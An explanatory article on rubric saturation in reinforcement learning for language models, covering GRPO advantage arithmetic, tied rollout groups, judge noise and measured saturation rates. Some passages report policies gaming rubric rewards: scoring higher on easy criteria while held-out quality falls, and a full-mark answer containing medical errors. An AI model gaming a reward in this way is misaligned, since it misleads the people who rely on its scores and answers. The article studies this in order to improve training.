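# Rubric saturation: when every sampled answer satisfies the criteria and reward variance collapses

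## Rubric rewards and what it means for a rubric to saturate

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train a language model against a rubric, a written list of grading criteria. The rubric saturates when every answer the model produces for a prompt meets the same criteria. The answers then receive equal scores, even though they may still differ a good deal in quality, and a training method that relies on score differences gets no signal from them.

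In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number (the reward), and an update makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics and code, a program can score answers easily and exactly by comparing the final number with the known solution or running the code against tests. No such program exists for advice to a parent whose baby has a fever, for a research report or for the script of a short film. Many different answers to such requests would be acceptable, and a single answer can be accurate but hard to follow. Open-ended requests like these make up 56.4% of language model use, according to a count by Chatterji and colleagues cited in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026).

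The older substitutes for an automatic check have known faults. Developers can train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, but *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this requires many human comparisons and that the model overfits to surface features such as length and formatting. Developers can also ask a second language model, the judge, to score an answer out of ten. *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* (Wolfe) lists the biases of such judges, including a preference for longer answers and for their own output.

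A rubric narrows the judge's job to a set of smaller questions. One prompt in the medical dataset that Gunjal and colleagues built is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 50-year-old, 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. Its rubric has seven criteria. The two with the top weight of 5 require the answer to apply a standard formula (base deficit × body weight × 0.3) and to recommend about 150 milliequivalents over the four hours. Explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first has weight 4, and noting that the deficit signals severe acidosis has weight 2. The only negative criterion, with weight −1, penalizes an answer that omits the danger of correcting too fast.

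### One training step

In each training cycle, the developer draws a prompt, and the policy (the model in training) writes several answers, with enough randomness that they differ. These answers form a rollout group, whose size, G, is usually 8 or 16 in the work discussed here.

The judge then decides whether each answer meets each criterion. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate judge call for each pair of answer and criterion, and each call returns a one-sentence reason and a pass or fail. Rubrics in Gunjal and colleagues' data average 7.5 criteria, so judging 16 answers this way would take 120 calls per prompt on average.

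An answer's reward is a weighted sum of the verdicts: the total weight of the criteria it meets, minus any penalties, divided by the most it could have earned. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method that most of this research uses, then updates the policy. It compares each answer's reward with the group's average and uses the difference to compute an advantage, which sets the direction and size of the change. The policy becomes more likely to write the answers that scored above average and less likely to write those that scored below average.

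GRPO applies one advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer, so the update contains no record of which criterion earned the points. Motwani and colleagues identify two main weaknesses of rubric rewards. One is this compression of many judgments into a single number, and the other is that a fixed rubric gives the policy an unchanging target to exploit.

### Separate verdicts or a single score

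A developer can also turn a rubric into a reward by giving the judge all the criteria and their weights and asking for one overall rating. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation, and they call the weighted sum of separate verdicts explicit aggregation. In their implicit version, the judge gives a whole number from 1 to 10, which they rescale to lie between 0 and 1.

*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a single score to avoid the cost of a separate judge call for every criterion. But a judge can also give separate verdicts on all the criteria in one call, as in *Rubric Dropout* (2026). Tyagi and colleagues kept to one call per criterion after measuring the tradeoff between cost and agreement with a stronger judge.

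The two forms also reward different behaviour. Under a weighted sum, an answer that misses the decisive point can make up the lost reward by meeting easier criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a bad case in medicine, where a small model's score on physician-written criteria withheld from training fell from 54.1 to 26.0 after training on a weighted sum. Scoring the same criteria as one list recovered nearly 40% of that drop.

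Separate verdicts are much more useful for finding saturation, though, because they show which criteria every answer passed. If every answer gets a single overall score of 8 out of 10, the developer can tell only that the judge found no overall difference, not whether the answers met the same criteria or different ones that the judge valued equally.

### How rubrics became a common training reward

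Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trace the idea to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which a fixed set of written principles guides a model's feedback on answers. Rubrics written for a single prompt were first used to test models. The best-known source of these rubrics is HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it. Each conversation has its own physician-written rubric, and together the rubrics contain about 48,000 criteria. Tyagi and colleagues later used the criteria for the English-language prompts directly as a training reward.

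*Rubrics as Rewards* (July 2025) did much to turn this kind of test into a training method. Gunjal and colleagues assembled two sets of about 20,000 prompts, one in medicine and one in science. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote the rubrics, one for each prompt, with access to a reference answer. The policy, a small open-weight model called Qwen2.5-7B, trained for 300 steps of GRPO, writing 16 answers per prompt for GPT-4o-mini to judge.

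The main baseline was a judge that gave a 1–10 rating without seeing a rubric. The best rubric variant, which used the single overall score, beat that baseline by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science. (In the first version, Gunjal and colleagues reported up to 28% on a 1,000-prompt portion of HealthBench.) A single generic checklist did worse than rubrics written for each prompt because it missed what each question required.

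A smaller experiment helps to show where the gain came from. Here Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, with reference answer | 35.9% |

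Using a rubric adds about eight points over the bare rating, and the expert knowledge in the reference answer adds roughly four more. Model-written rubrics performed about as well as human ones, which is a large part of why the method spread, because nobody has to pay physicians to write criteria for 20,000 prompts. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the headline 31% may reflect adaptation to that judge. The much smaller multiple-choice gain doesn't have this problem.

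Like most rubrics of the time, these were static, with criteria fixed before training. Later in 2025, researchers began to use evolving rubrics, whose criteria change during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) added criteria as training went on, and *DR Tulu* (2025) applied evolving rubrics to long research reports.

### Saturated, unreachable and informative criteria

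As the policy improves, a criterion in a static rubric that separated good answers from bad ones in the first week of training may no longer do so by the third. This change can be tracked with the pass rate, the share of answers in the rollout group that meet the criterion. A criterion is **saturated** when every answer in the group meets it, **unreachable** when none do, and **informative** when only some do.

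The table below takes four of the bicarbonate criteria and gives hypothetical verdicts for a group of four answers.

| Criterion (weight) | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula (5) | met | met | met | met | saturated |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours (5) | met | not met | met | not met | informative |
| Explains the partial correction (4) | met | met | not met | not met | informative |
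| Says the deficit signals severe acidosis (2) | not met | not met | not met | not met | unreachable |
| **Points out of 16** | **14** | **9** | **10** | **5** | |

All four answers earn five points for the formula. Removing that row would change the totals to 9, 4, 5 and 0 but leave the gaps between them the same. The acidosis row makes no difference either, because no answer earns points on it. The policy can learn only from the two middle rows, which still produce a large difference in reward, with the first answer nine points ahead of the fourth.

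So a saturated criterion is not an urgent problem. In Tyagi and colleagues' tests, roughly a fifth of all criteria were saturated even before training started. A saturated criterion can also still be useful. If the policy began to forget the formula, an answer without it would lose five points relative to answers that included it, and the criterion would be informative again.

Terms vary between papers. Tyagi and colleagues call unreachable criteria "dead" and informative ones "mixed", while *RuACT* (2026) groups saturated and unreachable criteria together as "inactive". An answer meets a criterion with a negative weight when it avoids the fault, as *RuACT* makes explicit. A penalty that no answer incurs is therefore saturated.

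All three labels describe a sample of answers at one moment, so a model may still be able to meet a criterion labeled "unreachable". *RuACT* took criteria that all eight sampled answers from a 4-billion-parameter model had failed, and drew 32 new samples. At least one new answer met the criterion in 17% of cases. Writing the missing criterion into the prompt raised the rate at which answers met it from 1.13% to 91.25%, which shows that the model could do what the criterion required but rarely did so unasked. A criterion can also appear saturated by chance, since a policy that meets it 95% of the time will still produce eight passes out of eight in about two-thirds of groups.

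### When a whole group saturates

The serious case is when the totals are equal. Suppose training continues until all four answers apply the formula, recommend the right dose and explain the partial correction, but still none mentions severe acidosis. Each now earns 14 points out of 16. This is a **tied group**, because all its answers receive the same total reward, and also a **saturated group**, because that shared total is high. No answer scores above or below the average, so Tyagi and colleagues set every advantage to zero and the prompt adds nothing to that step's update. Other prompts in the batch still contribute, but the computing time used to write and judge these answers is wasted.

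A group can saturate even if its rewards are not exactly tied. Chen and colleagues count a group as saturated when its mean reward is above one threshold and its reward spread, the standard deviation of the rewards within the group, is below another. Both conditions are necessary. A group in which every answer earns 5 points out of 16 also has no spread, but the policy is failing that prompt, and harder criteria would make the problem worse.

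In the *RuACT* medical training runs, three quarters of the groups contained both saturated and unreachable criteria. Such a group can still provide a training signal if at least one informative criterion remains. However, rewards can tie even when some criteria are informative. Suppose two answers apply the formula but omit the dose, two others give the dose but omit the formula, and all four explain the partial correction. Every answer earns 9 points because the differences in verdicts cancel out in the weighted sum. A developer who logs only total rewards would mistake this for a group of identical answers.

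Answers that all receive full marks can still differ in quality. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a chemistry question about how to test for carbon dioxide in a reaction. A criterion awards nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. One answer mentions this and adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which the person asking would want to know. Another mentions it and adds an accurate but unnecessary remark about how the product dissolves in acid. Both receive the full score, so training on that score does not steer the policy toward the first answer over the second.

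## Why a criterion that every answer passes gives no learning signal

GRPO compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt, so adding the same amount to every reward doesn't affect the comparison. A criterion that every answer passes does exactly that, so it gives no learning signal, whatever its weight. Once the important criteria are saturated, a minor one can therefore determine the whole update.

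### The cancellation, step by step

Number the criteria in a rubric j = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give them weights wⱼ. Let eᵢⱼ be 1 if the judge finds that answer i meets criterion j, and 0 if not. In the form that *RuACT* uses, the reward for answer i is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼeᵢⱼ / Z

where Z is the sum of the positive weights. The advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / (σ + ε)

where R̄ is the group's mean reward, σ is the reward spread, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

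The mean reward R̄ is the same weighted sum with the pass rate pⱼ in place of each verdict. Subtracting it from Rᵢ (centering the reward) therefore gives

Rᵢ − R̄ = Σⱼ wⱼ(eᵢⱼ − pⱼ) / Z

If every answer passes criterion j, then eᵢⱼ and pⱼ are both 1, so that criterion's term is wⱼ × 0, which is zero whatever the weight. Reweighting can therefore shift influence among informative criteria, but it can't make a saturated one contribute. A criterion that no answer can pass also has a zero term, because eᵢⱼ and pⱼ are both 0.

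The weight of the saturated criterion remains in Z. Suppose a developer deletes a saturated criterion worth 5 points from a rubric worth 14. Z falls to 9, so every answer's distance from the mean and the spread both grow by a factor of 14/9. The advantages therefore stay the same, apart from a negligible effect of ε. *Rubric Dropout* proves that any positive divisor shared by all the answers in a group cancels out of the standardized advantage, provided the rewards are not all equal.

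### How the least important criterion can steer the update

Suppose a rubric has four criteria with weights 5, 4, 3 and 2, and all four sampled answers pass the first three, but only two pass the last. Those two earn 14/14 = 1, and the others earn 12/14 = 0.857. The mean is 0.929 and the standard deviation is 0.071. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. These advantages depend only on the last criterion, which the rubric's writer considered least important, even though the other three carry 12 of the 14 points.

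If the answers had split two against two on the first criterion, the rewards would have been 1 and 0.643, and the advantages would still have been +1 and −1. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) points out that when a group contains only two reward values, standardized advantages depend on the share of answers at each value, not on the gap between them. This matters because the criteria that separate a policy's answers are not necessarily the ones people weighted most heavily, as Tyagi and colleagues found.

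The weights still determine how much each currently informative criterion counts relative to the others. Suppose one of the two leading answers had met the last criterion but failed the first. The four answers would then earn 14, 9, 12 and 12 points, and their advantages would be about +1.26, −1.54, +0.14 and +0.14. The answer that met the 2-point criterion but failed the 5-point one would have the lowest advantage.

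### Advantages with and without division by the spread

Some methods center the rewards without dividing by each group's spread. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed one, Dr. GRPO, in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, because that division gives extra weight to questions the model almost always answers correctly or almost always answers incorrectly. An older method, RLOO, compares each answer's reward with the average of the others. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, shows that this is the same as centering, up to a constant factor.

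The table shows how the two kinds of advantage change as the four answers approach full marks. In each row, the answers pass every criterion that isn't listed.

| Verdicts in the group | Reward spread | Centered only | Centered and divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers fail the 5-point criterion | 0.179 | +0.179, −0.179 | +1, −1 |
| Two answers fail the 2-point criterion | 0.071 | +0.071, −0.071 | +1, −1 |
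| One answer fails the 2-point criterion | 0.062 | +0.036, −0.107 | +0.58, −1.73 |
| All answers pass everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With centering alone, the signal fades gradually as the heavier criteria saturate, while with division it stays at full strength until the last difference disappears, then drops to zero. Saturated weights also shrink the advantages under centering alone, because nothing cancels Z. Deleting the three saturated criteria in the second row would raise the centered advantages from 0.071 to 0.5.

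An identity makes the sudden drop precise. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that the squared advantages in a group of G answers add up to

Σᵢ Aᵢ² = Gσ² / (σ + ε)²

This follows from the definition of the standard deviation, since the squared distances from the mean add up to Gσ². He and colleagues, who use the result to motivate a measure called the Advantage Collapse Rate, stress that the sum goes to zero as the spread does. But it stays close to G until the spread is about as small as ε. With ε at one millionth, which *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) gives as its training framework's default, a spread of 0.071 in a group of four gives a sum of 3.9999. The sum falls to half its maximum only at a spread of about 2.4 millionths. Pass-or-fail verdicts with whole-number weights rarely produce anything so small: in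 a group of eight, a single one-point difference on a 100-point rubric gives a spread of 0.0033. For such a rubric, the sum is in effect either G or zero. (Code that uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1, gives G − 1 in place of G.)

Updates can shrink even when the total size of the advantages stays constant. Bay and Yearick (2026) derive the update for answers that are either right or wrong in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. It points from the average wrong answer toward the average right one, and under GRPO its length is proportional to √(k(G − k))/G, where k is the number of right answers and G is the number of answers in the group. For eight answers, this factor is 0.5 when they split evenly and 0.33 when only one fails. Centering alone squares the factor, giving 0.25 and 0.11. Moving from an even split to a single failure therefore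 shrinks GRPO's update by about a third and the centered method's by more than half.

*The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) reports that advantages cluster near zero as accuracy rises, even though GRPO standardizes every group. In a group of eight with one failure, the seven passing answers each have an advantage of only +0.38, while the failure has −2.65. As such groups become common, most answers have small advantages and a shrinking number of failures have large negative ones.

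### Small differences and judge errors

The effect of a small reward difference depends on how large the other differences in the group are. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) analyzes a reward that combines a judge's score for a reasoning trace with the chance that an executor succeeds when it follows the trace. If the judge gives nearly the same score to every trace, the score has almost no effect because the differences in success are much larger. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* describes the opposite case, in which agents earned a small bonus for correctly predicting what they would observe next. In groups where every attempt at the task failed, this bonus could be the main difference left, and normalizing rewards within the group scaled it up to full-size advantages, however small its coefficient was.

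Fractional rewards, which rubrics produce, are especially prone to this effect. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, trained models to recommend films and tried rewarding each title by the share of Reddit users who had suggested it. If one list contains a title that only one of 40 users named and the other lists contain no hits, that list gets the same advantage as it would if all 40 had named the title. One training run with this reward diverged after about 850 steps. A different model trained normally once the researchers controlled list length, so they treat the amplification as a worst case, not the typical result.

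Dividing by a small spread magnifies judge errors as much as real differences. Suppose eight answers all meet four criteria, but the judge wrongly fails 1% of verdicts, independently of one another. With 32 verdicts per group, the judge makes at least one error in about 28% of groups. Those groups should produce no update, but they usually produce a full-strength one. If the judge marks down a single answer, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65 although it is as good as the rest. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) models the general case by adding independent, normally distributed noise to each true reward. Under this model, if an answer in a group of eight has a true reward one standard deviation from the group's mean, its advantage has the right sign 86% of the time when the noise is as large as the true spread. That figure falls to 61% when the true spread is a quarter of the noise.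 Most answers lie closer to the mean, so their advantages have the right sign less often.

### Why a 95% pass rate often looks like 100%

If each answer independently passes a criterion with probability p, all G answers in a group pass it with probability p^G, and the criterion looks saturated. The table gives this probability for the two usual group sizes. The last column gives the probability that all eight answers in a group pass all five criteria of a rubric, assuming that every criterion has the same pass probability and the verdicts are independent.

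| Chance that one answer passes | One criterion, G = 8 | One criterion, G = 16 | Five criteria, G = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 43% | 19% | 1.5% |
| 0.95 | 66% | 44% | 13% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 85% | 67% |

More criteria make a tie less likely, because a single failed verdict is enough to break it. But adding criteria quickly becomes less effective as pass rates approach 100%. When the pass rate on each criterion goes from 95% to 99%, the policy has only a little left to learn on each one, yet the share of groups that produce no update rises from about one in eight to two in three.

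Real verdicts are not independent, because careful answers tend to pass several criteria that careless answers fail. *Rubric Dropout* removed about half of each rubric's criteria and matched each removed criterion with the remaining one whose verdicts were most similar. The average correlation was 0.41 among criteria whose verdicts varied within the group. Positive correlation concentrates the failures in fewer answers, so more groups contain no failures. At the extreme, five criteria that always pass or fail together behave like one criterion, and the chance of a tie at a 95% pass rate is 66% instead of 13%. A real rubric with positively correlated verdicts falls between the two.

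A criterion's average pass rate across prompts can understate how often every answer in a group passes. Suppose a general criterion such as "uses plain language" has an average pass rate of 80%, but answers to half the prompts always pass and answers to the other half pass 60% of the time. Every answer will then pass in 51% of groups of eight, compared with 17% if the pass rate were 80% on every prompt.

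How often the answers in a group receive different rewards can matter more than how GRPO scales the difference. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) counted the training steps on which prompts with automatically checked answers produced an update, using groups of eight. A set of hard prompts produced updates on 2.14 steps per run on average, compared with 5.26 for easy prompts. When rewards did differ, dividing by their spread scaled the difference up about 17% more for the hard prompts than for the easy ones, so normalization does not explain why the hard prompts produced fewer updates. The hard prompts had too few successes, but the same arithmetic applies to criteria with too few failures. If a prompt comes up five times in a run, with eight answers each time, a criterion with a steady 99% pass rate has only about a one-in-three chance of ever giving answers in the same group different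 scores.

Larger groups find more of the rare failures, but the policy must generate each extra answer and the judge must check it against the rubric. Bay and Yearick calculate how many answers GRPO needs to recover 95% of the average update that an unlimited group would give. For a prompt that the policy gets right half the time, it needs 11. At a success rate of either 5% or 95%, it needs 69, and a group of eight recovers only 54% of that update.

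### Whether a learned baseline avoids the problem

A group of tied answers can still change the policy if the answers aren't compared only with each other. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an older training method, uses a second network to predict the reward that a prompt will earn, and subtracts this prediction instead of the group's mean. If all the answers earn 1 and the network predicted 0.95, each has an advantage of +0.05, so the policy changes.

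This does not solve the problem, because making some answers more likely must make others less likely, so equal pushes cancel out over many samples. Bay and Yearick restate the standard result that the expected gradient (the average update) stays the same when you subtract a baseline that does not depend on the answer. If every possible answer earns full marks, that average is zero, and any change to the policy is noise. If 5% of possible answers would fail, the small advantages contain some signal, but the average update is about as small as it would be with centered group rewards.

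Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a limit on its size. For a given prompt, the gradient of the expected reward can be no larger than

6Lγ × s^(2/3)

where L is the length of the output, γ measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to its parameters, and s is the standard deviation of the reward over everything the policy might write. The average reward does not appear in the formula, so a prompt whose answers all earn 0.4 is as stuck as one whose answers all earn 1. The same limit holds for PPO at the start of each of its iterations, before the policy has moved away from the version that wrote the answers. Adam, the usual optimizer, does not solve the problem either. It rescales the gradient of the whole batch, and the low-spread prompts still contribute little compared with the others. In experiments,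 raising the learning rate, changing the temperature and rewarding more varied output also proved inadequate.

The limit does not cover GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can enlarge a prompt's contribution to the update when the sampled answers get different rewards. If they all get the same reward, every advantage is zero, and rescaling cannot change that.

### Low variance slows learning even when the reward is accurate

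A policy can learn slowly even from a reward that ranks answers perfectly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the training time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the training reward under the starting policy, averaged over prompts. If V falls by a factor of 1,000, this lower bound rises tenfold. The result holds for gains in either the training reward or true quality.

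Accuracy in this work means the share of answer pairs that a reward ranks correctly. A judge that scores three answers 0.981, 0.982 and 0.983 can be perfectly accurate even though its scores have almost no variance. A saturated rubric is worse because it gives every answer the same score and so doesn't rank them at all.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters using RLOO, with a strong existing reward model as a stand-in for true quality. They compared five imperfect reward models with a version of the true reward that ranked answers the same way but gave them closer scores. True quality rose more slowly under this perfectly accurate reward than under the less accurate ones. Across the rewards tested, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true quality after one pass through the data. Accuracy on the policy's own answers had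 a correlation of −0.28, partly because the test deliberately included an accurate, low-variance reward. A measure that combined variance with accuracy predicted these early gains best, with a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy mattered more later in training, when the gains in true quality ended sooner under imperfect rewards and could reverse.

The theory makes two main simplifications. It assumes exact gradients followed in infinitely small steps, while real training estimates gradients from a few samples. The result about V covers ordinary language models, but the proof that training can be much faster with an inaccurate reward than with an accurate one assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible output. The experiments, including some with GRPO, suggest that the conclusions carry over to real training. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant does not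 help, because it amplifies the noise in the gradient estimate along with the signal, and in preliminary tests it did not change the trends.

For the same simplified policy, Razin and colleagues also prove that the best reward depends on the model being trained. They show that the same reward can produce fast learning for one policy and arbitrarily slow learning for another that starts with the same average quality. Learning from a fixed rubric can likewise slow down as the policy improves, even if the judge stays just as accurate.

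## How often rubrics saturate, and why hard prompts are affected

Between a sixth and just over a third of criteria are saturated in the training setups where researchers have counted. In the largest count, about a quarter of groups of sampled answers tie completely.

### Saturated criteria

Tyagi and colleagues measured saturation in two off-the-shelf models, Qwen3-VL-4B and Gemma 3 12B, before any rubric training. They sampled groups of answers to 1,300 prompts from HealthBench and their own set of questions about images, and GPT-5.4-mini judged every answer on every criterion. Depending on the model and dataset, 17–26% of criteria were saturated and another 20–33% were unreachable.

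A criterion's weight barely predicted whether it was saturated. On the HealthBench prompts, 24% of criteria worth one to three points were saturated, compared with 26% of those worth four and 24% of those worth five or more. Across both datasets, 45–51% of the weight within each category belonged to criteria that could not affect the update. Writing style showed the least variation during training on the image questions, because the model already met most style criteria at the start.

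*RuACT* collected its figures while training Qwen3-4B for 200 steps on the medical prompts assembled by Gunjal and colleagues. It sampled answers in groups of eight and used the larger Qwen3-32B as judge. Of the 122,768 resulting observations, each covering one criterion in one group, 35.69% were saturated and 25.19% were unreachable.

The saturated share is higher than in Tyagi and colleagues' count, but the prompts, rubrics and judge all differed, so training did not necessarily cause the difference. Most of the saturation in the *RuACT* run was present from the beginning. The saturated and unreachable shares together stayed at around 60%, and the proportion of groups with at least one saturated criterion rose only from 88.75% to 91.48%.

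Criteria that start out informative can saturate during training. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write video scripts. For each request, GPT-5.4 compared eight scripts from the untrained model and wrote criteria based on their differences. The paper plots the share of these initial criteria on which, by each point in training, all eight scripts had received full marks at least once. That share rises throughout training, and faster toward the end.

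The curve is cumulative, so it can only rise, but it steepened, probably because the criteria became easier for the model as it improved. Training passed through the requests twice. If the chance of saturation had stayed constant, the curve would have flattened on the second pass, because fewer criteria were left to saturate for the first time.

Saturation was also less common in these runs. In the best-performing version, training covered 10,688 groups, with eight judge calls per group, and replaced at least one saturated criterion in 3,336 of them (31%). The comparable *RuACT* figure is about 90%. Writing criteria from the model's own answers may explain part of the difference. But the script rubrics were also shorter, with three to eight criteria compared with an average of 9.6, and many criteria had several score levels.

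Many criteria that look saturated are not saturated on the next sample. In 940 cases where Tian and colleagues had replaced saturated criteria, they scored eight new scripts for the same request against the old criteria. All eight scripts earned full marks in only 56.0% of cases at the end of the first pass and 66.3% by the end of training. Smaller groups make it easier to mistake criteria for saturated. When the researchers looked at only four of the eight scores, 13.2% of cases appeared saturated although another script had fallen short, compared with 4.73% when they looked at six.

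### Tied groups

Most criteria can be saturated without most groups of answers tying. About 61% of the criteria in an average *RuACT* rubric were inactive, but that still left between three and four informative ones. In a separate check on 300 groups, the original rubrics gave the two answers different totals in 65.92% of pairs.

Chen and colleagues trained one model, Qwen3-8B, both to answer prompts and to write the rubrics, and counted how often all the answers in a group received the same score. Of 32,653 groups from seven points in training, 24.5% were exactly tied. Every answer scored at least 0.8 in 95.5% of the tied groups, and 0.2 or less in only 2.2%. They conclude that the ties came from criteria that every answer satisfied.

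But high scores were also common in untied groups. Every answer scored at least 0.8 in 75.4% of all groups, so most ties would have been high even if they had occurred at random. The published shares imply that about 31% of these high-scoring groups tied, compared with 4–5% of the rest. Part of this large difference arises because the rest include groups with scores on both sides of 0.8, which cannot tie.

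A bigger problem for this explanation is that Chen and colleagues used a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, as the judge for their single overall scores. A judge that gave 0.9 to any competent answer would produce the same pattern.

Tests by Chen and colleagues suggest that this judge missed real differences. They evaluated their rubrics on JudgeBench and RewardBench 2, which measure how well scores pick out the better answer. Replacing the small judge with GPT-5.4 raised the average from 35.0 to 62.2 on JudgeBench and from 49.2 to 65.7 on RewardBench 2. GPT-5.4 may have relied partly on its own knowledge of the subject, but the rubric writer was the same, so the small judge was clearly a limitation.

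The tie rate fell from 24.2% near step 50 to 22.4% near step 700. If the model were outgrowing its rubrics, we would expect the rate to rise, but the rubric writer was also in training, and its improvement could have offset the effect. The 24.5% is therefore a good count of ties but a much weaker estimate of how many groups had saturated rubrics.

Chen and colleagues also reran an earlier method that alternates between answer training and rubric training on a fixed schedule. On 100 fixed prompts, 27–32% of groups tied at each checkpoint through step 800, and 44% tied at step 1,000. With 100 prompts, the margin of error on the last figure is about ±10 percentage points. The increase is probably real, but the evidence for it comes from one checkpoint of one run.

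The share of rubrics in a valid format also fell, from 95% at step 800 to 82% at step 1,000, and the two checkpoints with the most invalid rubrics had the most ties. Malformed rubrics could account for some of the rise in ties.

### Hard prompts and hard criteria

A prompt is hard if few answers to it are good. A criterion is hard if only good answers pass it. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) makes the second idea precise with a formula from standardized testing. The probability that an answer passes a criterion is

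P = F(a(z − b))

where z is the quality of the answer, b is the difficulty of the criterion, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of passing rises with quality. F rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero, so b is the quality at which an answer has an even chance of passing.

Suppose F is the standard logistic curve, a is 2, an average answer has quality 1 and an excellent one has quality 3. On a criterion with difficulty −1, the average answer passes 98% of the time and the excellent one over 99.9% of the time. On a criterion with difficulty 2, the average answer passes 12% of the time and the excellent one 88% of the time. A hard prompt lowers the quality of typical answers, but its rubric can still consist entirely of criteria as easy as the first.

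None of the four counts above is broken down by prompt difficulty, so the evidence linking difficulty to saturation is indirect. The best evidence comes from *RuACT*. After ordinary GRPO training, Qwen3-4B earned about 54% of the available points on held-out medical questions, so these prompts were far from easy for it. If every criterion had a 54% pass rate, fewer than 1% would be saturated in a group of eight. The actual share during training was over a third, and most groups also had unreachable criteria. Criteria for the same prompt evidently vary widely in difficulty, so the prompt's overall difficulty is a poor guide to the difficulty of any one criterion.

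Rubric writers can also misjudge which criteria are hard. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) fitted the same kind of formula to a rubric for search results, whose five criteria were supposed to become steadily harder. On one dataset, TREC-DL, the third was easier than the second. The rubric was also most precise for documents ranked below the top ten. A long rubric can consist of easy criteria, although *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) assumes that prompts with more criteria are typically harder to evaluate.

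### A hard question with an easy rubric

The following example is constructed. A 68-year-old woman with a mechanical mitral valve had a brain hemorrhage five days ago while taking warfarin, a blood thinner. Her doctor asks when to restart it. The question is hard because restarting too early could cause another bleed, while waiting too long could let a clot form on the valve.

| Criterion (weight) | Average answer | Excellent answer | Verdicts |
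|---|---|---|---|
| Discusses the risks of bleeding and clotting (5) | Names both risks | Weighs them for a mitral valve, which is especially prone to clots | both met |
| Recommends a repeat brain scan (4) | Recommends one | Also explains which findings should delay the restart | both met |
| Recommends specialist input (3) | Suggests a cardiologist and a neurologist | Also explains what each needs to decide | both met |
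| Mentions blood pressure control (2) | Mentions it | Also gives a target | both met |

The average answer concludes that the timing depends on the patient. The excellent one proposes restarting in about the second week if the scan shows the bleed is stable, beginning with intravenous heparin because doctors can stop it quickly. Both earn 14 points out of 14, although only the second gives the doctor a plan.

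*RuACT* gives an example of a rubric becoming easy during training. The prompt describes a 39-year-old man with seizures, brain swelling and a very high ammonia level, and asks how his disease is inherited. The correct answer is X-linked recessive, because the test results point to a shortage of the enzyme OTC. None of the untrained model's eight answers gave that answer. Five of the ten criteria were unreachable, but all eight answers met the criterion for linking the test results to a urea cycle disorder, the family of diseases that includes OTC deficiency.

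After *RuACT* training, eight of the ten criteria were saturated. One answer met all ten despite containing medical errors. It attributed a related disease, argininemia, to the wrong enzyme, and it recommended supplements of orotic acid, which already builds up in patients with OTC deficiency. No criterion covered either error, so correcting the errors would not have raised the score.

### Why criteria end up too easy

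Many criteria check only that something is present. Tian and colleagues describe eight ghost-story scripts that all earned full marks for including the elements the user requested. A new criterion then required the story to explain its supernatural events. One script kept full marks because its reveal accounted for the earlier clues. Another got zero because it called the ghost a fear of failure and left the events unexplained.

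The same pattern appears in *RuACT*'s medical data. A second judge scored answers from 0 to 1 on criteria that every answer in the group had passed, and the scores differed for 71% of those criteria. Even tiny differences counted, so some may be noise from the judge.

Vague wording can also hide differences. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) describes a role-play rubric that included a rating for "logical coherence" but didn't define the term. A more concrete rubric modestly widened the gap between the same two models, from 26% to 30% of the scale.

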